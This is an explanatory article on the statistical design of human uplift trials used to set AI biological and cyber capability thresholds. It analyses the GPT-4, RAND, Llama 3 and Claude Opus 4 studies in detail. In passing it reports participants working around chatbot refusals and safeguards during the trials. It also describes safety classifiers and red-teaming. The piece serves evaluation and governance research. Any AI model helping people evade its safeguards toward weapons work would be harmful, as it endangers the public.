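# The statistical design of human uplift studies and their use in setting AI capability thresholds

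## What an uplift study measures and how to read its numbers

A human uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system improves people's performance on a task. This improvement is called uplift. Researchers give the system to some participants, withhold it from others, and compare the two groups' performance. Some researchers use these studies to learn whether AI makes programmers or lawyers more productive. In AI safety, the task stands in for something dangerous, often part of making a biological weapon.

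Before releasing a model, a developer has to judge whether it would help people do something dangerous enough to require stronger safeguards, such as misuse filters, access limits and security against theft of the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company says stronger safeguards should apply. The European Union's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and laws in New York and California require public reporting of safety evaluations (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, 2026).

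Developers long relied on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or exercises with known answers. They are cheap to run, and a low score is informative because a model that fails textbook virology questions is unlikely to be much use to someone working with a virus. A high score is harder to interpret. Once a model beats the experts whose results set the standard, the test has little room to measure further improvement and cannot distinguish a model that would help a novice slightly from one that would help a great deal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model "saturates" many of the company's most concrete and objectively scored tests, so Anthropic had to rely on more subjective evidence. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an OpenAI model as "highly capable" across a set of biology benchmarks, with mixed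 changes from earlier models. Such results don't show how many more novices would succeed at a dangerous task with the model's help.

Harder questions would only partly fix this, because a benchmark tests the model alone. A person using the model has to ask for the right thing, notice when an answer is wrong, and, in laboratory work, carry out the steps by hand. Red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model, does involve people. But Vaccaro, Song and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) that testers usually stop when the harmful content appears and rarely check what they could have found with a search engine.

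### How the experiment works

Researchers assign participants to the two groups at random. If people chose for themselves, motivated and computer-literate people would tend to pick the AI, and they might get better results for reasons unrelated to it. With random assignment, skill and motivation differ between the groups only by chance, and researchers can estimate how large a difference chance would produce. Randomisation does not prevent every problem that arises later in a trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which proposes 33 standards for these studies, warns that control participants may secretly use a chatbot and that the model may change partway through.

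The control group usually has the internet, and the AI group has the internet and the model. Someone planning harm would have the internet too, so the quantity of interest is what the model adds to ordinary tools. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a third condition in which the AI system does the task alone. Without it, researchers cannot easily tell whether a participant worked productively with the model or copied out its answer.

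Participants do a proxy task, a safe substitute for the dangerous one, such as a written plan, a set of questions, or harmless laboratory work that calls for similar skills. A serious weakness of the method is the uncertainty about how well success on the proxy predicts success on the dangerous task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest testing each proxy against similar safe tasks, and trusting it further only if it predicts more than a quarter of the variation in people's performance on them. This is a modest requirement, and meeting it doesn't show that the proxy predicts performance on the dangerous task, because no ethical study can compare the two.

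Where the work needs judgement to score, expert graders should not know which group produced it, because a grader who expects the AI to help may unintentionally give its users higher marks. This blinding is imperfect, because a chatbot's prose style can reveal the group, and participants always know whether they have the model. Before the trial starts, researchers should also name a primary outcome, the one measure on which the main conclusion will rest. This matters because if a trial has ten independent outcomes and the AI affects none of them, the chance that at least one passes the conventional 5% test by luck is about 40%.

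An uplift study's results also depend on which version of the model it tests. Anthropic ran its uplift trials for Mythos Preview on a helpful-only model, a version without the trained refusals. The trials therefore measured what the model can do, and a member of the public using a released product with its safeguards on would get less uplift.

### The wording of the thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model meets the threshold for known weapons if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. It meets the threshold for novel weapons if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing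 them. Anthropic adds that, for novel weapons, the user is a well-resourced team, the scarce experts number perhaps in the hundreds, and the comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses the same danger with a level named High. A model is High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats, according to the text reproduced in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. Counterfactual means beyond what novices could have done with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI is rewriting the framework, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), though the events that prompted the rewrite concerned cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*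 (2026), published in November, still sorts biological evaluations by High and a more severe level, Critical. Vaccaro and colleagues quote a similar promise in Google's framework to track help with "high impact cyber attacks".

None of these phrases contains a number. Suppose that in a trial, 5% of novices succeed with the internet and 15% succeed with the model. One reader could call this tripling significant help, while another could object that 85% of the people with the model still failed. The wording does not settle who is right, and neither would a larger trial, because the two readers agree about the data.

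Anthropic ran into this problem with its own threshold for novel weapons, which used to refer to models that "significantly help" threat actors. In April 2026 Anthropic conceded that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already did this simply by making people more productive. It said this was not the risk it had in mind. The threshold was revised the next month (Anthropic, 2026) and is now clearer about who the user is and what kind of expert the model would replace, but it still sets no success rate. The threshold for known weapons still uses "significantly help". In discussing Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes this threshold, but it applied strong safeguards anyway.

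The baselines are also out of date. OpenAI compares with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's evaluations of Mythos Preview compare with those of 2023, but a control group recruited today searches an internet full of AI-written answers. If those answers help the control group, the trial will understate uplift relative to either year. More generally, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* criticizes many thresholds for not specifying whether the human baseline includes AI assistance.

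### An invented trial with 80 participants

Suppose researchers assign 40 novices to a control group and 40 to an AI group. Two people in the control group and six in the AI group complete the task, so the success rates are 5% and 15%.

Researchers commonly express the gap in two ways. The risk difference is the AI group's success rate minus the control group's, here 10 percentage points, meaning that ten more people succeed for every hundred who get the model. The uplift ratio is the AI group's performance divided by the control group's, here 3. When both are success rates, statisticians call it a risk ratio. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it has no units, so researchers can compare a trial scored in minutes with one scored in marks. But the ratio doesn't show how often people succeed without the model. A rise from 0.1% to 0.3% and a rise from 20% to 60% both give a ratio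 of 3, though the second means 200 times as many additional people succeed.

The ratio also becomes unstable when few people in the control group succeed. In the table, the AI group always has 6 successes out of 40 people, and only the number of successes in the control group changes. The last column shows the probability of getting that number of control successes if the true control rate is 5%.

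| Control successes (of 40) | Risk difference | Uplift ratio | Chance of this count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 points | infinite | 13% |
| 1 | 12.5 points | 6 | 27% |
| 2 | 10 points | 3 | 28% |
| 3 | 7.5 points | 2 | 19% |
| 4 | 5 points | 1.5 | 9% |

One more or one fewer success changes the risk difference by 2.5 points, but it can halve the risk ratio, double it, or make it infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues propose treating an infinite ratio as a flag for a new capability that warrants the highest scrutiny because, they argue, the AI has enabled people to do something they could not do before. This makes sense if the baseline is zero, but zero successes in a trial of this size is weak evidence of that, because 0 of 40 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

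A confidence interval shows how far chance might have pushed the estimate. It is a range produced by a method that contains the true effect in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. For a risk difference, the simplest version takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in the estimate:

standard error = √[0.05 × 0.95 / 40 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 40] ≈ 0.066

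The 95% interval therefore runs from about −3 to +23 percentage points, and methods designed for small counts give a slightly wider one. The interval for the ratio runs from about 0.6 to 14. So the trial is compatible with a model that gives no help or slightly hinders novices, and also with one that lets an extra fifth of them succeed. A developer who reported only "threefold uplift" or only "no significant difference" would leave out most of the information in the data.

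That second phrase refers to the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the AI had no effect. If the model made no difference to anybody, the same eight people would have succeeded in either group, and the split of six to two would be due to the random assignment. If researchers repeatedly reshuffled the 80 people, they would get a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 26% of the time. The p-value is therefore 0.26 (this calculation is Fisher's exact test), well above the customary cut-off of 0.05. This does not mean there is a 26% probability that the model is harmless. It also does not show that the effect is small. Showing that requires researchers to set a margin before the study, which is the largest effect they would still count as acceptably small.

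Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If the true success rates were exactly 5% without the AI and 15% with it, a trial with 40 people per group would reach p < 0.05 about a third of the time by the usual approximation, and closer to a fifth of the time with Fisher's test, so it would probably miss the effect. Any result in favour of the AI that passed Fisher's test would also overstate the true difference of 10 percentage points, because the smallest difference that passes with groups of this size is 15 points (0 successes against 6).

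### How many participants a trial needs

Researchers can work out the required size in advance. To compare two success rates, p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of participants in each group is

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The two z values come from the normal (bell-shaped) curve. The first, z_α, sets the protection against false alarms and is 1.96 for a two-sided test at 5%. The second, z_β, sets the power and is 0.84 for 80%. The square brackets hold the random variation in the two groups' outcomes. The difference in the denominator is squared, so halving the effect that a trial must detect roughly quadruples its size. For 5% against 15%:

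n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.0475 + 0.1275] / 0.10² ≈ 138

The invented trial had 40 people per group but needed at least 138. The formula slightly underestimates the number needed when successes are rare, and an exact test requires somewhat more people.

Researchers disagree about how strictly a trial should guard against error. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in this field missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm, and they ask for 95% power with the usual 5% significance level. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a much stricter significance level, 0.5%, for new causal claims. The two standards require samples of similar size. To detect a difference between 5% and 15%, the first raises the requirement to 228 people per group, and the second, at 80% power, raises it to 233. Each adds roughly a hundred people per group, which reduces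 missed effects under the first standard and false alarms under the second. A trial that met both would need 347 per group.

Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest planning a study to detect the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, and they give a fivefold uplift as an example. The number of participants needed also depends on how many people succeed unaided. At 95% power, detecting a rise from 5% to 25% takes 77 people per group, while a rise from 1% to 5%, also fivefold, takes 467. Tasks that hardly anyone completes unaided are often the most realistic, and they require the largest trials.

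Many trials score participants on a scale instead of counting successes. The natural unit is then the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. With 80% power and a two-sided 5% test, the smallest difference in means that a trial can reliably detect is about

2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) standard deviations

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. The 2.8 is again 1.96 + 0.84, and the square root is the standard error of the difference when scores are in standard deviations. With 40 people per group the answer is 0.63. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect that large puts the average member of the AI group ahead of about 73% of the control group. With ten per group the formula gives 1.25, and the true figure is closer to 1.3, because very small groups also give a poor estimate of the spread. The average AI user would then have to outscore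 about 90% of the controls before the trial could be relied on to notice.

For a given number of participants, a study can detect smaller differences when its groups are equal in size. With forty people, the smallest detectable difference is 0.89 standard deviations if they are split 20 and 20, but 1.1 if they are split 8 and 32. If participants work in teams and each team hands in one piece of work, the sample size in the formula is the number of teams.

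Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers about 16 uplift studies, six of them on biology. Sample sizes ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. A study that splits 110 people evenly between an AI group and a control group can reliably detect a difference in average scores of about 0.53 standard deviations or more. If 5% of the control group completes a task, the success rate in the AI group would have to reach about 23% for a study of this size to reliably detect the difference.

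## The first trials: GPT-4, RAND's red teams and Llama 3

In the first seven months of 2024, three organisations published uplift trials. OpenAI tested GPT-4, RAND (an American nonprofit research organisation) tested two chatbots that it did not name, and Meta tested Llama 3. None of the trials found a statistically significant uplift. The models are now long out of date, so the trials are mainly of interest for their design and for what the researchers concluded from so few participants.

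### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists who had PhDs and professional laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people from each cohort to a control group with the internet and 25 to an AI group that also had GPT-4. Everyone answered five research questions, one for each stage of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Each question concerned a different agent, so nobody could combine the answers into one plan.

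Graders did not know which group each answer came from. They scored each one from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether it had the key steps), completeness (whether it had the details needed to carry them out) and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and asked participants to rate its difficulty.

With GPT-4, experts scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 points higher on completeness. Students scored 0.25 and 0.41 points higher, respectively. OpenAI saw no clear effect on the other three metrics. None of the differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

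The trial cannot separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the model version, so the experts' apparently larger benefit may not be due to their expertise. The experts had a helpful-only version, while the students had the public one and spent a fair amount of time trying to get round its refusals. About 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal, against 1% of the experts'. OpenAI acknowledged that the completeness scores are also problematic, because chatbots write at length, whereas people searching the web do not always write down every detail they find.

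With 25 people per group, the formula for the smallest reliably detectable difference gives

2.8 × √(1/25 + 1/25) ≈ 0.79 standard deviations

An effect that large would put the average GPT-4 user ahead of about 79% of the control group. OpenAI acknowledged that its study could detect only very large effects. It stopped at 100 participants partly because of cost and partly because every additional participant would learn something about making biological threats.

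The scoring rule probably made small effects even harder to detect. Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that participants who missed an early step got no credit for later steps, even correct ones. They could score about the same as people who had found nothing. OpenAI's reason was that failing a basic step would also stop a real attempt. But when one slip loses many marks, random variation between people tends to increase, and a trial needs more participants to detect the same effect.

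### Correcting for fifty comparisons

The figure of 0.79 applies to a single test. OpenAI ran a separate t-test, a standard comparison of two averages, for each of five metrics on each of five tasks in each of two cohorts, making 50 tests in all. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 40% with ten independent tests and about 92% with 50.

OpenAI guarded against this with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. It did not state the number it used, but for 50 tests the new level is

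0.05 / 50 = 0.001

This correction keeps the chance of any false alarm across the whole set at or below 5%, but it makes real effects much harder to detect. With 25 people per group, a one-sided test at the 0.001 level (one that looks only for improvement, as OpenAI's did) can reliably detect a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations. It would detect a true effect of 0.8 standard deviations only about a third of the time. The correction is also stricter than necessary when the same people produce all the scores, because the test results then tend to agree.

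OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had tested only that measure, without a correction. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, focused on this in a February 2024 critique. He argued that the Bonferroni correction is meant for "fishing expeditions", in which a researcher tries many comparisons with no prior hypothesis and reports the one that succeeds. In his view, OpenAI had an obvious question from the start, whether access to the model makes people more accurate, and a single question needs no correction. He thought that by applying one, OpenAI had underreported a risk, probably by accident.

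He was right about the main point, that a modest gain across many tasks can be clear in the total and still fail every one of 50 separate tests. The footnote also allows a rough estimate of the effect size. If it refers to the experts, their gain of 0.88 points was at least 1.68 standard errors, the minimum for significance in a one-sided test with groups of this size, which corresponds to nearly half a standard deviation or more.

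However, OpenAI did not name any of its five metrics as the primary outcome. Choosing total accuracy afterwards, because it passes, would be a mild form of the fishing that Marcus described. I think this is a minor objection because accuracy was a natural choice, but choosing it in advance would have avoided the problem.

Some of Marcus's other evidence is weaker. On each of the five tasks, more experts scored at least 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it, and Marcus compared this to five coin flips that all come up tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so if random assignment put a few stronger biologists in the AI group, they could have raised its results on every task. Marcus also highlighted the formulation task, where 4 of 25 experts reached that score with GPT-4, compared with 1 of 25 without it. That is a fourfold difference, but Fisher's exact test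 gives a p-value of 0.35, and Marcus picked out this task after seeing the results.

He called for a larger study of experts, with a single test fixed in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend reporting both raw and corrected p-values, along with effect sizes and confidence intervals, so that readers can see when a conclusion depends on the correction.

### What score would matter

OpenAI tried to decide which scores should cause concern by counting how many participants reached 8. It chose 8 because very few people scored 9 or 10 on any task except ideation, although in principle only a 10 meant that a participant had completed the task. A threshold of 7 gave similar results. On almost every question, more people reached 8 with GPT-4, though again no difference was statistically significant.

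OpenAI said it did not know what these increases meant. It had hoped to build a "tripwire" that would signal when a model needed more caution, but concluded that nobody yet knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous. That amount would also change as laboratory services made it easier to turn information into a physical threat. Like Vaccaro and colleagues, OpenAI considered a missed danger potentially far worse than a false alarm.

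This makes "at most a mild uplift" hard to justify. "At most" is a claim about the upper end of the confidence interval, and "mild" requires a judgment about how much uplift would matter. If the experts' gain in total accuracy barely passed the uncorrected test, its 95% interval would extend to about 1.9 points, more than twice the estimate.

OpenAI became more cautious as its models improved. In June 2025, its head of safety systems expected some successors of o3, a reasoning model, to reach the High level for biology, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* rejected waiting for a biological attack before deciding which safeguards were sufficient. The company then classified ChatGPT Agent, which can browse websites and carry out multi-step research, as High, according to NTI's *Risky Business*.

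### RAND's teams

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) studied teams of three researchers who played attackers. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan for a biological attack in one of four fictional scenarios. In every scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others had the internet and a chatbot, either LLM A or LLM B.

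Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 to 9 for feasibility, discussed their disagreements and then scored the plans again. Each plan's "viability" score was the square root of its biological score times its operational score, so a plan that was strong on one and very weak on the other got a low score.

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
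|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30, which is 0.22 points below the four without one. The p-value was 0.64.

Although 36 people took part in these teams, they produced only 12 plans and so only 12 scores. Counting each person separately would enter every score three times and make the result look more precise without adding any information. Statisticians allow for this with the formula

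effective sample size = N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where N is the number of people, m is the size of each team, and ρ measures how similar teammates' results are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers) to 1 (identical). Teammates who share a score have a ρ of 1, so the effective sample size is 36 / (1 + 2) = 12. Mouton and colleagues correctly analysed teams. Their 12 scores give a 95% interval for the effect of a chatbot from about −1.25 to +0.80 points. Treating the 36 people as independent would have narrowed it, wrongly, to about −0.7 to +0.3.

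With only four control teams, one unusual team can change the result. The internet-only team in scenario 4 spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of the exercise and got the lowest score in the control group. Without that team, the gap between the two groups would almost double, from 0.22 to 0.40 points.

Mouton and colleagues estimated that they could have detected a difference of about 1.0 point. That is roughly the smallest observed difference that would have been significant, so they would have missed a true effect of that size about half the time. For 80% power, the true effect would have to be about 1.4 points. They also estimated that detecting a difference of 0.22 points would take a sample ten times as large. Based on the spread of their scores, doing so with 80% power would take about 33 times as many teams, or roughly 400.

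Differences between teams affected the scores more than the chatbots did. The researchers added three teams to scenario 3. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third knew language models well but had no background in biology or operations, and its score of 5.24 was the highest of all 15 teams. It had an advantage in the scoring, because only four experts assessed its plan and they skipped the formal discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Even so, three teams with the same chatbot and the same scenario scored 1.25, 3.24 and 5.24. The researchers attributed the top team's success mainly to its careful reading of the scientific literature, with little help from the chatbot.

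Refusals also weakened the comparison. LLM A declined many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the web. LLM B was more willing to answer, but getting past its safeguards and checking its answers took time. Suppose a model without refusals would add one point to a plan's score, and refusals block 60% of this help. The measured effect would fall to 0.4 points, and the trial would need about six times as many teams because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect. RAND tested no helpful-only model, so its results apply to chatbots with their safeguards on.

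### Meta's tests of Llama 3

Meta released Llama 3 for anyone to download and modify, so it could not count on the model's refusals to limit misuse. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes two uplift trials, one on cyberattacks and one on chemical and biological weapons.

The cyber trial had 62 volunteers from Meta's staff, half of them experts in offensive security and half with technical backgrounds but no security expertise. Each spent an hour on a simulated hacking challenge with the internet, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with the internet and Llama 3. Comparing each person's two results removes much of the variation that was a problem in RAND's study. With 31 people in each cohort, such a trial can reliably detect an average change about half as large as the standard deviation of the individual changes.

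But everyone worked without the model first. Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024), in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, which has the fuller results, acknowledged that participants may have used techniques in the second session that they had just learned in the first. That would make Llama 3 look more helpful than it was. Some participants may also have had less time in the second session because it ran into scheduled meetings, which would have the opposite effect. Meta could have balanced out much of these effects by having half the participants start with the model and by swapping which challenge they did with it.

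Novices completed 22% more phases of the attack with Llama 3 and finished each phase about nine minutes faster on average. Experts completed 6% fewer phases. Neither difference in phases completed was statistically significant, and no novice completed a whole challenge. Wan and colleagues called the uplift "negligible" but noted that the study could detect only large effects. Their written results give no confidence interval, so readers cannot tell how far above 22% the novices' true gain might be.

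Meta published even less about the chemical and biological trial. Teams of two, with either no formal training or a moderate amount, had six hours to write a plan for a fictional attack. Control teams could use the internet, and the others also had Llama 3 with web search, tools for running code and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. This setup was stronger than OpenAI's, in which GPT-4 had no tools. Experts scored the plans on four stages of an attack, and Meta found "no significant uplift".

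The paper does not give the number of teams, their scores or a confidence interval. Meta wrote that a power analysis had shown its sample to be large enough, but did not state what size of effect the sample was large enough to detect. It also reported that the result held when it analysed the two model sizes, or chemical and biological scenarios, separately. This adds little reassurance, because each of those comparisons used only some of the teams and so had less power than the main one. Meta nevertheless concluded that releasing Llama 3 carried a low risk of increasing the danger from such weapons.

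### Reading "no significant difference" as "no difference"

Mouton and colleagues cautioned that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". Yet RAND's abstract states that existing models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack, and Walsh quotes a stronger version, that language models "do not increase the risk". OpenAI had called its own result inconclusive, but a newsletter item titled *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* said the study had found GPT-4 "no more risky than online search".

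This reading leaves out much of the information in RAND's scores. The teams with chatbots scored 0.22 points lower than the control teams, but Mouton and colleagues would still have reported no significant difference if they had scored 0.8 points higher.

The low scores themselves are a better reason for reassurance, because no team, with or without a chatbot, wrote a plan that the experts rated as satisfactory. That supports a limited conclusion about what these teams could do with the chatbots of summer 2023, and the conclusion does not depend on a significance test.

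An equivalence test would have compared the confidence interval with a margin. RAND's interval, which ends at +0.80, would have met a margin of one point but not half a point. RAND, OpenAI and Meta did not report setting a margin.

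## Anthropic's weapons-planning trials and the safeguards on Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Anthropic published how much uplift it would find worrying and how much it would accept, three months before it reported results for its next model, Claude Opus 4. OpenAI, RAND and Meta had not reported doing this the year before. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards than any earlier Claude model, partly because of an uplift trial with only 8 to 10 people per group. Human uplift trials were rare at the time. In July 2025 an index by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, listed one for Anthropic and none for six other developers.

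### Two rounds of trials

Anthropic ran the first round of trials for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which it released in February 2025. One trial used Anthropic employees, and another used outside participants from a contractor, Sepal. Participants had 12 hours across two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet, and the AI group could also use Sonnet 3.7 with its safeguards removed.

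In the second round, Anthropic used only outside contractors and gave them up to two days. One group had only the internet, a second also had Opus 4, and a third had the internet and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. The models again had no safeguards. In both rounds, the consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans with a detailed rubric that gave credit for key steps. Anthropic did not report whether it assigned people to groups at random, or whether the graders knew which group had written each plan.

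| Trial | Internet only | Internet and Claude | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7, Sepal participants | 24% ± 9% | 50% ± 21% | about 2.1 |
| Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic employees | 27% ± 9% | 57% ± 20% | about 2.1 |
| Sonnet 4 | 25% ± 13% | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Opus 4 | 25% ± 13% | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

The last two rows share one control group. If its members happened to be weak planners, both ratios are too high.

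Before the first round, Anthropic had stated that an average score of 80% in the AI group would indicate that a model had reached its threshold for known weapons. Scores below 50% would suggest that several key steps were wrong. After further analysis of the threat, Anthropic also derived two levels for the uplift ratio. A ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk, and a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. These levels were for a "real-world" trial, in which people would also need practical skill, materials and persistence, but Anthropic applied similar levels to written plans to be conservative. In the second round, it used the two ratio levels again and did not mention the 80% score.

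### An interval for the Opus 4 ratio

Anthropic did not explain what the figures after the ± signs are. They could be standard deviations (the spread of individual scores), the half-widths of 95% confidence intervals, or standard errors (the chance variation in each average). The result depends heavily on which of these they are.

Suppose first that they are standard deviations and that each group had nine people. The standard error of each average is then

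13 / √9 ≈ 4.3 percentage points

A ratio cannot fall below zero but can rise a long way, so statisticians usually calculate its interval on a logarithmic scale. This requires each standard error as a fraction of its own average:

control group: 4.33 / 25 ≈ 0.173

Opus 4 group: 4.33 / 63 ≈ 0.069

The two fractions combine into the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio:

√(0.173² + 0.069²) ≈ 0.186

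Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.365, and e^0.365 is about 1.44. The interval runs from the estimate divided by this factor to the estimate multiplied by it:

2.53 / 1.44 ≈ 1.8 to 2.53 × 1.44 ≈ 3.6

A correction for such small groups widens this slightly, to about 1.7 to 3.8. The same method gives these uncorrected intervals for the other readings:

| If the ± figures are | Opus 4 ratio | Sonnet 4 ratio |
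|---|---|---|
| standard deviations | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| 95% half-widths | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.95 to 3.0 |
| standard errors | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

The third reading is unlikely. A standard error of 13 points in a group of nine implies a standard deviation of 39. With an average of 25 on a scale from 0 to 100, most people would have to score near 0 and a few near 100, but Anthropic reported that every participant's plan contained critical failures. Choosing between the other two readings is harder. Elsewhere in the same document, Anthropic gave ± figures for refusal rates from tens of thousands of prompts, and those figures are much too small to be standard deviations. This favours the second reading, although a different team ran the refusal tests.

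The estimate for Opus 4, 2.53, is below the acceptable level of 2.8, so the model would have passed if Anthropic had looked only at the estimate. But the interval extends above 2.8 under every interpretation, so the trial could not show that the uplift was acceptable. Most of the uncertainty comes from the control group, because an error of a few points is a much larger share of its average score of 25 than of the assisted group's 63. With nine controls, the ratio would have reached 2.8 if one of them had scored about 23 points lower.

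The trial supports the claim that Opus 4 helped people write higher-scoring plans, since both plausible intervals lie entirely above 1. The 38-point gain equals about 2.9 standard deviations on the first reading and 1.9 on the second, so even a trial this small could detect it.

Opus 4 also helped more than Sonnet 4 did, by 21 points, with an interval of roughly 4 to 38 on the second reading. The evidence that Sonnet 4's uplift was acceptable is weaker. The interval for that uplift stays below 2.8 on the first reading but not on the second, and Anthropic tested an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one.

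Both plausible intervals for Opus 4 end below the worrying ratio of 5, but this is little reassurance. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, pointed out that five times the control group's 25% is 125%. If the rubric stops at 100%, the ratio could not have exceeded 4, even if every participant had written a perfect plan. Anthropic did not publish the range of the scale. It also expressed the worrying level as a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which Ho and Berg guessed was the gain divided by the AI group's score. The arithmetic fits their guess, since a ratio of 5 gives (5 − 1) / 5 = 0.8. If they are right, 0.8 is the same level in different units and just as unreachable.

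### Why Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards

Anthropic sorts its protections into AI Safety Levels, and it had to decide whether Opus 4 needed level 3 (ASL-3) or could stay at level 2. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from 14 May 2025, required Anthropic to show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold for ASL-3. If it could not, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic anticipated in the policy that a model might need ASL-3 safeguards for a substantial period without being demonstrably close to the threshold.

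Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, and it called the safeguards a "precautionary, provisional action". Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said in Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, published by TIME, that the company did not know for sure that the model was risky, but that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

The uplift trial was one of several pieces of evidence, and they did not all point the same way:

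- Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the models over three days. They found substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in parts of the process of acquiring a weapon, though it still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.
- Anthropic tested the models working alone on two long virology tasks. It treated scores below 50% as ruling out the threshold and scores above 80% as evidence of crossing it. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other.
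- On 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 beat the experts on 17, well short of the 27 that would have caused concern and one fewer than Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic considered the grading of this test unreliable.
- Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

Anthropic had also largely decided on the safeguards in advance. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it resolved to put the stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It wanted to have the protections ready before they were needed and to practice running them. A low score in the trial might therefore not have changed the decision at release, but it could have mattered later, because Anthropic said it might remove the protections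 if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

The decision on Sonnet 4 depended more on the evidence, because keeping that model at level 2 required Anthropic to rule the risk out. Anthropic cited the trial, Deloitte's view that Sonnet 4 was similar to Sonnet 3.7, and the virology tasks. But Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on those tasks, between Anthropic's two cut-offs, so the scores did not rule the risk out. The evidence for Sonnet 3.7 had been similarly inconclusive. Its virology score was 69.7%. If its ± figures are 95% half-widths, the intervals for the uplift ratio in its two trials reached about 3.7 and 3.4, above the acceptable level. Anthropic still judged Sonnet 3.7 sufficiently far from the threshold, but warned that the next model might not be. Anthropic therefore weighed the evidence as a whole rather than applying its numerical levels mechanically, and outsiders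 cannot reconstruct how much the uplift ratio contributed.

The safeguards include classifiers, separate AI models that monitor what users ask and what Opus 4 answers, and block a limited class of information about biological weapons. Anthropic also applied more than 100 security controls against theft of the model, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. It expected the safeguards to add moderate computing costs and wrongly block some requests. No regulator required these measures, and as Perrigo noted, the company itself judges whether it is following its policy.

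### Whether a doubled score doubles the chance of success

Anthropic's ratio levels are easiest to understand as ratios of people's chances of success, so that a ratio of 5 would mean five times as many people could build a weapon. The trial measured average scores, which can rise much faster or much more slowly than the chance of success.

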